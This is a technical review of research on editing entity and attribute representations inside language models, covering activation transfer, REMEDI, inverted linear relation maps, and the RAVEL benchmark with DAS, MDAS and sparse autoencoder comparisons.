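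Those scores need some care because the real selective part was positive in most pairs of questions. An edit that gave every question the same tiny push toward its own answer would therefore also have passed the statistical test that Chen and colleagues set for the two larger models. The size of the improvement is better evidence. Across the second and third sets, the transfer lowered selective error by 34–36% in these models, while a change recorded for the wrong pair of entities altered it by between −9% and 5%.

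### "Tell me about X"

In many of the source questions, the relation comes before the name, so the change recorded at the name may already reflect the question. To remove this influence, Chen and colleagues recorded changes in two prompts that mention no specific relation, "Tell me about X." and "What do you know about X?"

These neutral changes worked nearly as well as changes recorded in questions about the other relation. In plain format, they removed 39–45% of the error on Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, compared with 42–51% for the other changes. A planned test on the third set found no reliable difference between the two kinds of change in any of the six models, though with only 31 blocks it could have missed a small one. Most of what carries over seems to depend on the entity rather than on the question in which the researchers recorded it.

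They then used the neutral change to find out where the selective part comes from. They added this change, with identical vectors, at the name's tokens in both target questions, one about the developer and one about the language. Any tendency of each question to move toward its own answer therefore had to come from how the model processed that question.

Depending on the model, the identical change lowered selective error in 60–83 of the 99 blocks, and by 0.16–1.69 nats on average. Random changes of the same size, and the neutral change for a different pair of entities, lowered it by at most 0.22 nats. The effect passed its planned tests in all six models, but in Llama 1B it was small and was not significant after a stricter correction for the study's 223 tests. This experiment used the opening marker for Llama and Gemma and changed only the name's tokens, so its results don't contradict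 the weak selective results for small models in plain format.

The same vector can therefore have different effects in different questions, which a purely additive model could not produce. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* suggests how this could happen. In four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, changing the relation in a prompt changed which attention heads read the entity's last token far more than changing the year did. The heads most sensitive to the relation also helped produce the right answer. If different heads read JDeveloper's state in the two questions, they can take Oracle from it in one and Java in the other.

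Chen and colleagues found evidence for the same route in Qwen and Llama. When they stopped the answer positions from attending to the name's tokens in later layers, only 3–15% of the benefit of a change at those tokens remained. In Gemma, more than half remained, so in that model much of the information must reach the answer through other tokens.

The neutral control doesn't show whether the entity's state is a bundle of attributes or only a pointer, because the same vector could produce different answers to different questions in either case.

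### What the transfer leaves behind

A transfer might remove only half of the error because the recorded change is specific to the question it came from, or because the model has already moved part of the information away from the name. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues ran the target question itself with JDeveloper, took the change from that run, and added it only at the name's tokens.

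Even this change removed only 32–58% of the error at half depth. Changes recorded in questions about the other relation removed 28–54% at the same tokens, two to seven percentage points less in each model. So at the name itself, the change carries over from one question to another almost intact. The larger loss arises because information from the old name has already reached later tokens by half depth, consistent with Agarwal's finding that control over the answer passes from the entity's token to the final token.

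Depth matters for the same reason. A transferred change at the name's tokens, a quarter of the way through the layers, removed 47–76% of the error. The effects at different tokens are also not additive. Making the target's own changes at the name and at the later tokens separately removed a combined 49–69% of the error, whereas making both in the same run removed all of it.

### One vector or one for each token

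Many methods for steering models use a single vector. The simplest version here takes the change at the last token of the name and adds it to every token from the name onward. In all six models, adding this vector at its original size produced larger errors than making no change. The researchers then tried 90 versions, varying where they recorded the vector, how many prompts they averaged over, where they added the vector and how large they made it. For each model, they chose the version that did best on the first set of questions and tested it on the other two sets.

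The best single vector removed 13–48% of the error. Span-aligned addition, which copies the change at each token of the name to the matching token in the target and stretches only the changes that come after the name, removed 47–70%. The difference was statistically reliable in five of the six models, or four under the stricter correction. The exception was Llama 8B, where the best vector removed 45% and the aligned changes removed 56%.

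Aligned changes probably do better because each token needs a different change. The tokens of "JDeveloper" have different states, and later tokens in the question contain only what they have picked up from the name. A single vector changes them all in the same way. When the researchers kept the vector's direction but adjusted its size at each token to match the aligned changes, it did better than no change in five of the six models, so part of the problem is that a fixed vector is too large in some places. Even at the name's tokens alone, aligned changes had 0.30–0.49 nats less error than one repeated vector. Averaging the vector over sixteen contexts, rather than taking it from one, brought no detectable gain, so noise in a single recording is an unlikely explanation.

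By contrast, adding a change and replacing a state gave nearly identical results. Overwriting the name's states with those recorded for JDeveloper, much as Wang and Xu did, gave results within 0.06 nats of those from adding the change at the same tokens. This is expected, because subtracting SLIB's state and adding JDeveloper's leaves something close to JDeveloper's state.

### From scores to written answers

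How successful a transfer appears depends heavily on the measure. In 75–89% of cases, replacing the name's states gave the same most likely first token of the answer as typing the new name. The unedited question gave that token in 13–44% of cases. The 75–89% range is closer to the success rates of Wang and Xu's entity swaps.

Chen and colleagues also let the models write up to 16 tokens freely. With aligned changes from questions about the other relation, the models gave exactly the same answer as with the real replacement for only 5–23% of targets. Recording the changes in questions about the right relation raised this only to 5–26%, so the choice of source question was not the main obstacle. One difference from the contrast measure is that an early deviation in free writing can alter everything after it, whereas the model is given the earlier tokens of the answer when "Oracle Corporation"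 is scored.

An exact match is a strict standard, because two differently worded answers can both be right. The models also often didn't know the facts. With the new name typed into the question, their written answers contained a correct published answer for only 11–39% of targets. For those targets, the transferred change led to a correct answer 81% of the time in Qwen 0.5B, compared with 31% for the unedited question. In Llama 1B, the figures were 28% and 27%.

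A related weakness is that the answer contrast often compares two strings the model would almost never write. In the small models in plain format, the median combined probability of all the candidate answers ranged from about one in 250 million to one in 40,000, partly because only the exact published wording counts. The contrast can still measure how much of a response carries over from one question to another, but a large shift toward "Oracle Corporation" doesn't necessarily mean that the model would name Oracle as the developer.

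## Adding an attribute to an entity: REMEDI and inverted linear relations

The changes that Chen and colleagues transferred carried everything that distinguishes JDeveloper from SLIB. Changing one fact about SLIB would require a vector for that fact alone. In 2023, two teams tried to compute such a vector. One method, REMEDI, converts a written statement of the new fact into a vector. The other, inverting a linear relation, starts from the desired answer and works back to the entity. Both teams worked mainly with GPT-J.

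### From a sentence to a vector

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced REMEDI, short for "representation mediation". One of their examples makes the model treat a man called John as an oboist:

1. Run the model on a sentence stating that John plays the oboe, and average its hidden states over the words "plays the oboe". Call this average h_attr.
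2. Multiply h_attr by a matrix W and add a fixed vector b.
3. Run the model on "John went to work at" and add the result to the hidden state at "John", in one layer only.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual.

The new state at "John" is

z = h_entity + W·h_attr + b

If the edit works, the model should now give a high probability to "the concert hall". Every edit in a dataset uses the same W and b, so editing a different person or adding a different attribute requires no new training.

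A simpler way to find W and b would be to train a classifier that detects from a person's hidden state whether he plays the oboe. But a classifier can pick up information that has no effect on what the model writes. Hernandez and colleagues therefore trained W and b on the model's output, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. For an edit that moves London Bridge to Arizona, the target answer is "Arizona" and the prior answer is "London". Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

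L = L_target + λ₁·L_prior + λ₂·L_KL

- L_target = −log p(Arizona | z) falls as the new answer becomes more likely.
- L_prior = log p(London | z) falls as the old answer becomes less likely.
- L_KL adds up the changes in the model's predictions at the tokens between the name and the answer. It measures each change by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Without this term, training could produce a vector that makes the model write "Arizona" everywhere.

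None of the three terms directly protects the entity's other attributes. A vector that made the model place London Bridge in Arizona but also stop treating it as a bridge could still achieve a low loss.

REMEDI worked well on people the model knew nothing about. The researchers identified people by first name only, such as Anita, and had GPT-J rank 28 possible occupations for each. With a sentence from each person's biography in the prompt, GPT-J ranked the right occupation first 55% of the time. Adding REMEDI's vector for that sentence raised this to 71%. Without the sentence, accuracy was 5%, and the vector alone raised it to 66%, so the vector could replace the written sentence. In the larger Llama 2 13B, the vector alone raised accuracy from 4% to 64%, but it added almost nothing when the sentence was in the prompt (71% to 72%).

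### Overwriting known facts

Well-known entities are a harder case, because the model already associates them with other facts. For these, the researchers used CounterFact, a set of false facts such as "Megan Rapinoe plays tennis" that came out of the work on ROME, a method that inserts a fact by changing the model's weights. They trained REMEDI on 5,000 of these facts, tested it on another 5,000, and reported several scores:

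- Efficacy is the share of cases in which the new answer becomes more likely than the old one.
- Neighbourhood is the share of predictions about similar entities that stay the same.
- Consistency is the overlap in wording between the model's text about the edited entity and Wikipedia texts about other entities that really have the new attribute.
- Essence is the overlap in wording between the model's continuations of a prompt such as "London Bridge is" before and after the edit. It is meant to capture how far the entity remains itself.

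| Method | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the new fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| Substitute the name of an entity that has the attribute | 79.9 | 100 | 33.0 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| ROME (weight edit) | 100 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |

REMEDI's perfect neighbourhood score follows from its design, since a runtime edit at "London Bridge" cannot affect a separate prompt about Tower Bridge.

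Substituting another name in the prompt, such as "Harrods" for "Versace" to move a company's headquarters to London, is the textual equivalent of whole-state replacement. Little of the original entity survives, as the essence score of 7.5 shows. Even though the new name belongs to an entity that really has the attribute, GPT-J gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one only 79.9% of the time. REMEDI raises this efficacy to 98.2%, so its vector probably pushes the model toward the answer more strongly than an ordinary representation of the fact would.

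The advantage over prompting depends on how well prompting itself works. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked 80.2% of the time here, but only 14–19% in Wang and Xu's experiment, which used different models, facts and wordings.

Hernandez and colleagues conclude that REMEDI preserves most of an entity's original features. The essence scores don't clearly support this, since REMEDI's 24.8 is slightly below ROME's 27.0 and well below the 40.5 for prompting. The scores are also hard to interpret because the continuations were randomly sampled. Even two continuations from an unedited model would differ, and they report no score for that comparison.

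REMEDI generalized to new attributes. About a third of the test cases used an attribute absent from training, and efficacy in these cases was 95.5%, compared with 99.5% for attributes seen in training. W therefore seems to have learned a general conversion rather than a list of answers.

### Euler the opera composer

One edit gave the mathematician Leonhard Euler the attribute "domain of activity is opera". When the prompt stated this, GPT-J still described Euler as the most prolific mathematician of the 18th century. With REMEDI's vector, it described him as a composer of opera, born in Venice, who had studied at an academy in Rome.

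Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that this Euler has lost some of his identity as a Swiss academic, but they also find the inference sensible, because opera has stronger ties to Italy than to Switzerland. Venice would be a reasonable guess for the birthplace of a man known only to have composed operas in the 18th century.

But we also know that Euler was born in Basel, and learning that he had written operas would give us little reason to doubt it. Mozart, for example, wrote operas and was born in Salzburg. Musical training follows from the edit, at least loosely, so the academy in Rome can count as generalization. The move to Venice is better described as a loss of specificity. The model seems to have filled in the biography of a typical opera composer instead of adding opera to the facts about Euler. The essence score cannot distinguish these two changes, since both reduce the overlap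 with the original text.

Some other edits caused errors that can't be explained as inferences from the edited fact. After an edit stating that Wiener schnitzel comes from Japan, GPT-J described the dish as a Japanese anime series. An edit that made Munich the twin city of London led the model to write that London is a city in Munich.

The length of the added vectors may be part of the reason. On CounterFact, REMEDI added vectors that were substantially longer than the original states. Later layers rescale each state before using it, so when the added vector is very long, the original state makes up only a small share of the result.

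A separate experiment tested inference more systematically, using ordinary nouns. Drawing on features that people associate with 541 concepts, the researchers added a new feature to a concept, such as "is made of metal" to "olive", and measured how the probabilities of other features changed. Features that tend to accompany the new one, such as "is shiny", gained 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 points when the prompt only stated the new feature. Unrelated features gained 0.2 points. The concept's original features changed by only 0.5 points on average, but some rose and others fell, which is expected if some original features, such as being edible, are incompatible with being made of metal.

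The training method weakens this result as evidence that the model draws its own conclusions from an edit. For this experiment, the researchers trained REMEDI on pairs of features that often occur together, with one as the attribute to add and the other as the target to make more likely. The rise in related features is therefore partly a direct result of the training, although the test used pairs that were not in the training set.

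### Whether the vectors match the model's own encoding

If REMEDI had found the directions in which GPT-J itself stores attributes, the same vectors should also be useful for reading those attributes. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by computing d = W·h_attr + b for a true attribute of an entity ("located in London") and a false one ("located in Arizona"), then checking which vector aligned better with the entity's unedited state. If the false one did, they predicted that GPT-J would get the fact wrong.

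These predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with GPT-J's errors, compared with 0.09 in a control that used a GPT-J with random weights. The correlation was 0.19 in Llama 2 13B and only 0.05 in GPT-2 XL. The vectors that change the model's answers are therefore only loosely related to whatever the model normally uses, so REMEDI's high efficacy is weak evidence of how the model stores facts.

### A linear map from entity to answer

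In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) started from the model's own computation instead of training an editor. They tested whether a simple formula could replace everything the model does between reading an entity and naming its attribute. The team included two of REMEDI's three developers, Hernandez and Andreas.

For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer. Let o be the last layer's state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function o = F(s). Near any particular state s₀, a straight-line approximation to this function is

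F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J·(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that gives the change in each coordinate of o for a small change in each coordinate of s. If F is close to linear for a relation, then J should be similar for every musician. The researchers therefore averaged over eight examples:

W = average of Jᵢ  and  b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢ·sᵢ

This gives a linear relational embedding, or LRE:

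LRE(s) = β·W·s + b

In practice, W underestimates how steeply the output changes between one entity and another, so β scales W up. The researchers used β = 2.25 for GPT-J. Unlike REMEDI, this method needs no training, because W and b come directly from the model's derivatives.

The team measured faithfulness, the share of new entities for which the map's top-ranked token matches the model's own. They tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts and scored only facts that the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model's answer for more than half of the entities. Faithfulness was 88% for a country's capital and 95% for a verb's past tense, but only 7% for a person's father and 6% for a company's chief executive.

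The map can also recover a true fact from an entity's internal state when the prompt has led the model to write a false one. The researchers wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the map for the relevant relation, such as capitals, to the entity's state at its last mention, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

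### Running the map backwards

Because the map is linear, it can be inverted to find a change in s that should produce a different answer. Suppose we want GPT-J to treat Miles Davis as a guitarist. The singer Cat Stevens plays the guitar, so he can supply the answer:

1. Run "Miles Davis plays the" and record s and o. The model predicts "trumpet".
2. Run "Cat Stevens plays the" and record the final state o′. The model predicts "guitar".
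3. Subtract the final states to get o′ − o.
4. Convert this difference into a change at the entity, Δs = W†·(o′ − o).
5. Run the first prompt again with s + Δs in place of s.

The formula in step 4 follows from writing the map for both musicians. Without β, o = W·s + b and o′ = W·s′ + b, where s′ is Cat Stevens's state. Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels b and leaves o′ − o = W·(s′ − s), so inverting W gives s′ − s, the change needed in the entity's state. After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band".

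W† is a partial inverse of W. Some directions in s barely affect o, and a full inverse would magnify noise by dividing by those tiny effects. The researchers kept only the directions with the largest effects, so for instruments they used 198 of GPT-J's 4,096.

In principle, this edit is more selective than replacing Davis's whole state with Stevens's, because it uses only a difference between answers and changes Davis's state in a limited set of directions. The method selects those directions because they affect the model's answer about his instrument, but they could also affect its answers about his genre or nationality.

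An edit counted as successful if the new answer became the model's top prediction. Averaged over the 47 relations, edits succeeded 81% of the time, while average faithfulness was 59%.

| Relation | Map matches the model's answer | Edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete's sport | 76% | 94% |
| Musician's instrument | 59% | 76% |
| City's country | 44% | 89% |
| Company's headquarters | 21% | 49% |
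| Person's father | 7% | 28% |
| Company's chief executive | 6% | 31% |

Relations with more faithful maps were also easier to edit (correlation 0.84). Edits usually did better than the map itself, probably because an edit only has to move the state in roughly the right direction. The model's own layers then compute the rest, including whatever the linear approximation misses.

Hernandez and colleagues treated replacing s entirely with s′ as the upper limit on what an edit could achieve. For the relations they plotted, inverted edits stayed close to this limit across layers. Both methods worked less well in deeper layers, as did Agarwal's patches at the entity's token. Putting o′ itself at the entity's token did not follow this pattern, which suggests that the inverted edit does more than write the answer there.

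An edit can match full substitution and still change other attributes, and the researchers did not report measuring whether Davis keeps his birthplace or genre. They compared a few of the model's continuations before and after editing and found them fluent, but noted that editing was not the focus of the work.

The success rates are also somewhat generous. The researchers chose the layer and the number of directions separately for each relation to maximize editing success. They also checked only the first token of each answer, which they note inflates scores when many answers begin alike. Editing a person's university had a reported success rate of 91%, but the data contained only 54% as many distinct first tokens as universities. An edit meant to move someone from one "University of ..." to another might therefore count as a success even if it changed nothing.

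### A reusable direction for each attribute

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, removed the need to borrow an answer from a particular second entity. They inverted the map for several examples with the same answer and averaged the results into one direction, for instance for "located in France". To move London to France, they subtracted the direction for England from London's state and added the one for France:

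Δs = β·‖h‖·(v_France − v_England)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of London's hidden state, the two directions have length 1, and β is 0.075 for Llama 2 7B. They made this edit at every layer so that later tokens could not attend to unedited states.

Directions from the inverted map made the new answer more likely than the old one in 78% of cases in Llama 2 7B and 84% in GPT-J. This is an easier test than making the new answer the top prediction. Directions from a standard linear classifier succeeded in 69% and 76% of cases, and directions from averages of hidden states in about 55%. The inverted map's directions therefore affected the output more than directions that only distinguished the groups.

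Chanin and colleagues also found that directions from earlier layers worked better for editing, while directions from later layers worked better for identifying which attribute an entity had.

### Relations without a good linear map

Hernandez and colleagues found no robust linear map for about half the relations. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, but none of the linear methods tested reached more than 6% faithfulness on this relation. The model must therefore compute the answer in a way that a single linear step from one layer does not capture.

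The relations with the worst results tend to have people or companies as answers. The researchers suggest that a model may be unable to encode so many possible answers linearly in one layer, and may instead work out the answer over several. The low score for fathers also fits Yu and colleagues' example of Mozart's parents, where deeper layers combine the entity with the relation to find the answer. For facts like these, the entity's state may not contain a complete attribute to edit.

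A model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing from a surname, so it may not have stored the fact. GPT-J correctly names Clint Eastwood as the father of Sam Eastwood, but Chanin and colleagues found that it gives the same answer for almost any invented person with that surname.

The 48% figure also depends on the method. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on more examples per relation and used them to predict each attribute's output vector directly from the entity's state. They found a linearly decodable signal in all five language models and all five entity categories they tested, and they think the earlier result was negative partly because it relied on Jacobians from a few examples. But a trained probe can find information that the model itself doesn't use in that way, so this result doesn't show that all these attributes can be edited linearly.

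### Linear relations in newer models

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on the more recent OLMo-3-7B and found faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers, almost the same as in GPT-J.

They explain this by how strongly an entity's name prompts the model to mention an attribute. "France", for example, prompts it to mention the capital, but a person's name usually doesn't prompt it to mention their father's name. To measure this, they built an "entity lens", which applies Jacobians from the neutral prompt "{} is known for" to an entity's state and ranks possible next words. Although the lens has no information about the relation, the higher it ranked the model's answers for a relation, the more faithful that relation's linear map tended to be. The rank correlation was 0.74 across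 28 relations, and ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models.

Rohweder and colleagues cite a related explanation from a 2025 study by Jack Merullo and others, which found that linear maps are more faithful when the entity and the answer often appear together in the training data. In OLMo-3-7B, this frequency correlated with faithfulness at about 0.46, a lower correlation than the entity lens achieved.

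The number of possible answers matters too. If there are only two, a map can often be right even if the entity's state doesn't strongly evoke the answer. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* reports a similar effect for a different task, using linear probes to identify the relation a sentence expresses. On Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the probes were less precise for relations with many possible answers.

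In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe instead of Jacobians. They trained it to reproduce the probabilities that a model assigns to all the possible answers. For the tense of a sentence, the probe's average error was about 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B but 0.23 in Gemma 2 2B, where 0 is a perfect match. Linearity also varied with the layer and the wording of the question. These were properties of whole sentences, so the results are better evidence that linear structure is uneven in general than that it is uneven for facts about entities.

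### What the maps extract

Whether a relation's map is specific to that relation matters when editing a single attribute. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the entities of every other relation. They worked mainly with GPT-J and saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

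Many maps were interchangeable. Three maps extract the gender that a model associates with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait, and all three scored around 65% on one another's entities. The occupation map even did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Maps involving countries formed another interchangeable group. Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as "the country connected with this", rather than a specific relation. If so, an edit that inverts the map for a dish's country of origin might also change other answers that depend on the same property.

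The constant b also contributes to the map's faithfulness. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) compared the full map with a version without b. On 14 grammatical relations in GPT-J, such as plurals, removing b lowered faithfulness only from 95% to 90%. On other relations, including facts about the world, faithfulness fell from 61% to 40%. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that some components promote many answers of the requested kind, whatever the entity.

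Rohweder and colleagues tested what each part of a map contributes. They selected 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and split the maps for capitals and largest cities into a constant and a term that depends on the country. The complete map for capitals gave the correct answer for 12 of the 22 countries, and its constant alone gave none. Replacing its country term with the one from the map for largest cities still gave 12 correct capitals. Combining the constant for largest cities with the country term for capitals reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

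The country terms of the two maps are therefore partly interchangeable, and the constant strongly affects which city the map outputs. Inverting a map removes the constant and uses only W, so an edit meant to change Australia's capital might well change its largest city too. None of these newer studies tested such edits. The success rates for inverted maps were measured on GPT-J, Llama 2 and other models released by 2023, and they reflect only whether the intended answer changed.

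## Moving one attribute and leaving the rest: the RAVEL benchmark

Huang and colleagues designed RAVEL to score a swap on both the attribute it should change and those it should leave unchanged. The benchmark covers 23 attributes across five entity types.

| Entity type | Number | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
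| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person form |
| Physical object | 563 | Category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, industry, workplace, associated gender |

The receiver is always a prompt to be completed with an attribute, such as "Paris is in the continent of". The donor can be another such prompt or a Wikipedia sentence that only mentions its entity. For tests on Llama 2 7B, the researchers selected 2,800 entities and the prompt wordings on which the model was most accurate. It completed 94–97% of these prompts correctly without an edit, so gaps in its knowledge explain few of the failures.

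### Scoring a swap

Suppose a swap should move only the continent from Tokyo to Paris. The table compares this ideal result with two much cruder ones.

| Question about Paris | Nothing changes | Only the continent changes | Paris becomes Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| Country | France | France | Japan |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |
| Time zone | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris | Asia/Tokyo |
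| Latitude | 48 | 48 | 35 |
| Longitude | 2 | 2 | 139 |
| **Cause** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Iso** | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Average** | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The Cause score is the percentage of swaps after which the target attribute takes the donor's value. The Iso score, short for isolation, is the percentage of answers about the other attributes that keep the receiver's value. The overall score gives them equal weight:

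Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Swapping the two cities perfectly therefore scores about 50, and so does an edit with no effect. A method has to score above that to show any ability to separate attributes. The model's occasional mistakes lower these two baseline scores slightly, while pairs of cities that share a language or continent raise them, because one answer can then count as both changed and unchanged.

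Whole-state replacement at the last token of the name scored only 40.5 on unseen entities and 39.5 on unseen wordings. The edit is the same whichever attribute is the target, so if every answer had matched either the donor or the receiver, Cause and Iso would have added up to at least 100. A score of 40.5 means they added up to 81, so the edit did not exchange the entities cleanly, and roughly a fifth of the answers or more matched neither entity. One likely reason is that the patch left the rest of the name in place. Hochman and colleagues found that later tokens also draw on the entity's states from layers below the patch.

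### Learning which directions to swap

A subspace swap needs a matrix P that covers the directions for one attribute and no others. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns these directions from examples. For the continent of a city, it works as follows:

1. Start with k random directions at right angles to one another. In Llama 2 7B, each is a list of 4,096 numbers, and together they form the rows of a matrix W.
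2. Run the donor, "Tokyo is a large city", and the receiver, "Paris is in the continent of".
3. Make a subspace swap at the last token of the city's name, with WᵀW as the matrix P.
4. Let the remaining layers run and compute the loss, −log p(Asia).
5. Adjust W to reduce the loss, keep the model's own weights fixed, and repeat with many other pairs of cities.

The directions acquire their meaning only from the examples used in training.

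Nothing in this loss protects the language of Paris. If W covered everything that distinguishes Tokyo from Paris, the model would answer "Asia" and the loss would be low. Huang and colleagues therefore developed a multi-task version, MDAS, which makes the same swap in questions about the other attributes and penalizes any departure from the receiver's answers:

L = −log p(Asia | continent question) − average of log p(Paris's own value | each other question)

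REMEDI's training had no equivalent of the second term.

The researchers tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. MDAS scored high with about 160 of the state's 4,096 dimensions, or 4%. But for most attributes, DAS and MDAS did even better with 512 or 2,048, so the relevant information is not necessarily confined to a small part of the state.

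### Results on Llama 2 7B

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with several others in two settings. In one, they trained on half of the entities and tested on unseen entities. In the other, they kept the same entities and tested on new wordings, or contexts.

| Method | What it swaps | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state replacement | The entire state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
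| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions along which states vary most | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features from a learned dictionary | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions a classifier needs to read the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary masking | Individual coordinates of the state | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task binary masking | The same, with a penalty for side effects | 53.7 | 53.9 |
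| DAS | Learned directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | The same, with a penalty for side effects | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods that learned from the effects of actual swaps did best on unseen entities. Even the best score is only 10 to 16 points above what an edit could score by doing nothing. Cities were also much easier than the other four entity types. On unseen entities, MDAS scored 73.4 for cities but between 49.5 and 60.9 for the others.

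Separate Cause and Iso scores give a clearer picture of what each method does. These are the results for unseen entities:

| Target attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| City's country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| City's language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| City's latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
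| City's longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Verb's past tense | 92.0 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 88.4 |

For cities, the penalty in MDAS greatly improves Iso but lowers Cause somewhat. The continent result is good evidence that continent is a separate attribute, since the swap transfers the continent in 69% of cases and leaves 92% of the other answers unchanged.

For verbs, by contrast, DAS in effect replaces the whole verb and MDAS leaves it almost unchanged, so both score about 50. The pointer hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which answers change together or not at all. The pattern would make sense for verbs, because "talked" and "talks" both follow from the spelling of "talk", and storing them separately would add little.

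Birth years fail before separation becomes an issue, because the swapped state rarely carried a usable birth year at all. No method gave an unseen Nobel laureate the donor's birth year more than 2.3% of the time. That includes PCA, which usually scored best when it swapped the most directions and which moved the laureate's field 78.3% of the time. The researchers edited laureates at layer 7, where a linear classifier could read the birth year of only 1% of unseen laureates. The classifier was right every time for laureates in its training data, presumably because it could identify each person and had learned the matching year. MDAS may get a similar advantage from entities it was trained on, which would help explain its higher score on unseen contexts.

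The results also depend on the layer. For a city's country, MDAS found directions with a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onward, but Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaked. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually separates the attributes as it processes the name, which fits the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. But a swap at layer 16 also leaves the model fewer layers than a swap at layer 8 in which to infer a new language or continent from the new country, and this could explain some of the rise in Iso.

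### Newer models and sparse autoencoders

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B as part of *MIB*, a wider benchmark of interpretability methods. They used three attributes of cities. Half of the questions were about the target attribute and half were about the others, so an edit with no effect would again score around 50. They trained DAS on both kinds of question, which makes their version similar to MDAS. The table gives the score at the best layer, first for Gemma and then for Llama.

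| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85, 83 | 67, 64 | 70, 70 |
| Mask over plain coordinates | 71, 80 | 65, 59 | 58, 64 |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 72, 72 | 56, 57 | 59, 57 |
| Whole-state replacement | 62, 62 | 57, 53 | 56, 57 |

Learned directions again did best, and continent was again the easiest attribute to isolate. Replacing the whole state scores above 50 here, probably because many pairs of cities share a continent, country or language.

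The weak results for sparse autoencoders are surprising, because researchers designed them to separate overlapping concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, and researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning. If one feature stood for "in Asia", they could change a city's continent by copying only that feature.

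In the original RAVEL tests, swapping autoencoder features usually had little effect. On unseen cities, it transferred the language only 5% of the time and left 92% of the other answers unchanged. Part of the reason may be that Huang and colleagues chose the features with a classifier, and the features that predict a language need not be the ones that affect the model's answer. But Mueller and colleagues chose features by their effects and still found them no better overall than plain coordinates of the hidden state.

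Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made RAVEL one of eight standard tests for sparse autoencoders in *SAEBench*. They convert the hidden states for Paris and Tokyo into features, train a mask that selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and convert the result back into a hidden state. Among the more than 200 autoencoders they trained, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, scored best at the usual levels of sparsity. Scores also tended to be higher when more than 400 features were active at once, although researchers normally aim for 20 to 200 so that a few features describe each state.

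Scores on this version are often around 0.7 out of 1, but much of that may come from the trained mask. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders whose dictionaries had to stay close to their random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders reached 0.78, while normal ones scored about 0.72 to 0.74. Completely random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62. With 73,728 directions available, training a mask can apparently produce a fairly selective swap even if the individual directions mean little. The results are evidence that selective swaps exist in Gemma, but only weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own units.

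Random variation in the test explains little of this. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on one autoencoder and found an average score of 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The Cause score varied far more, by 0.019. Since the average barely changed, Iso must have fallen by nearly as much as Cause rose, so the runs seem to have ended at different points on the same trade-off.

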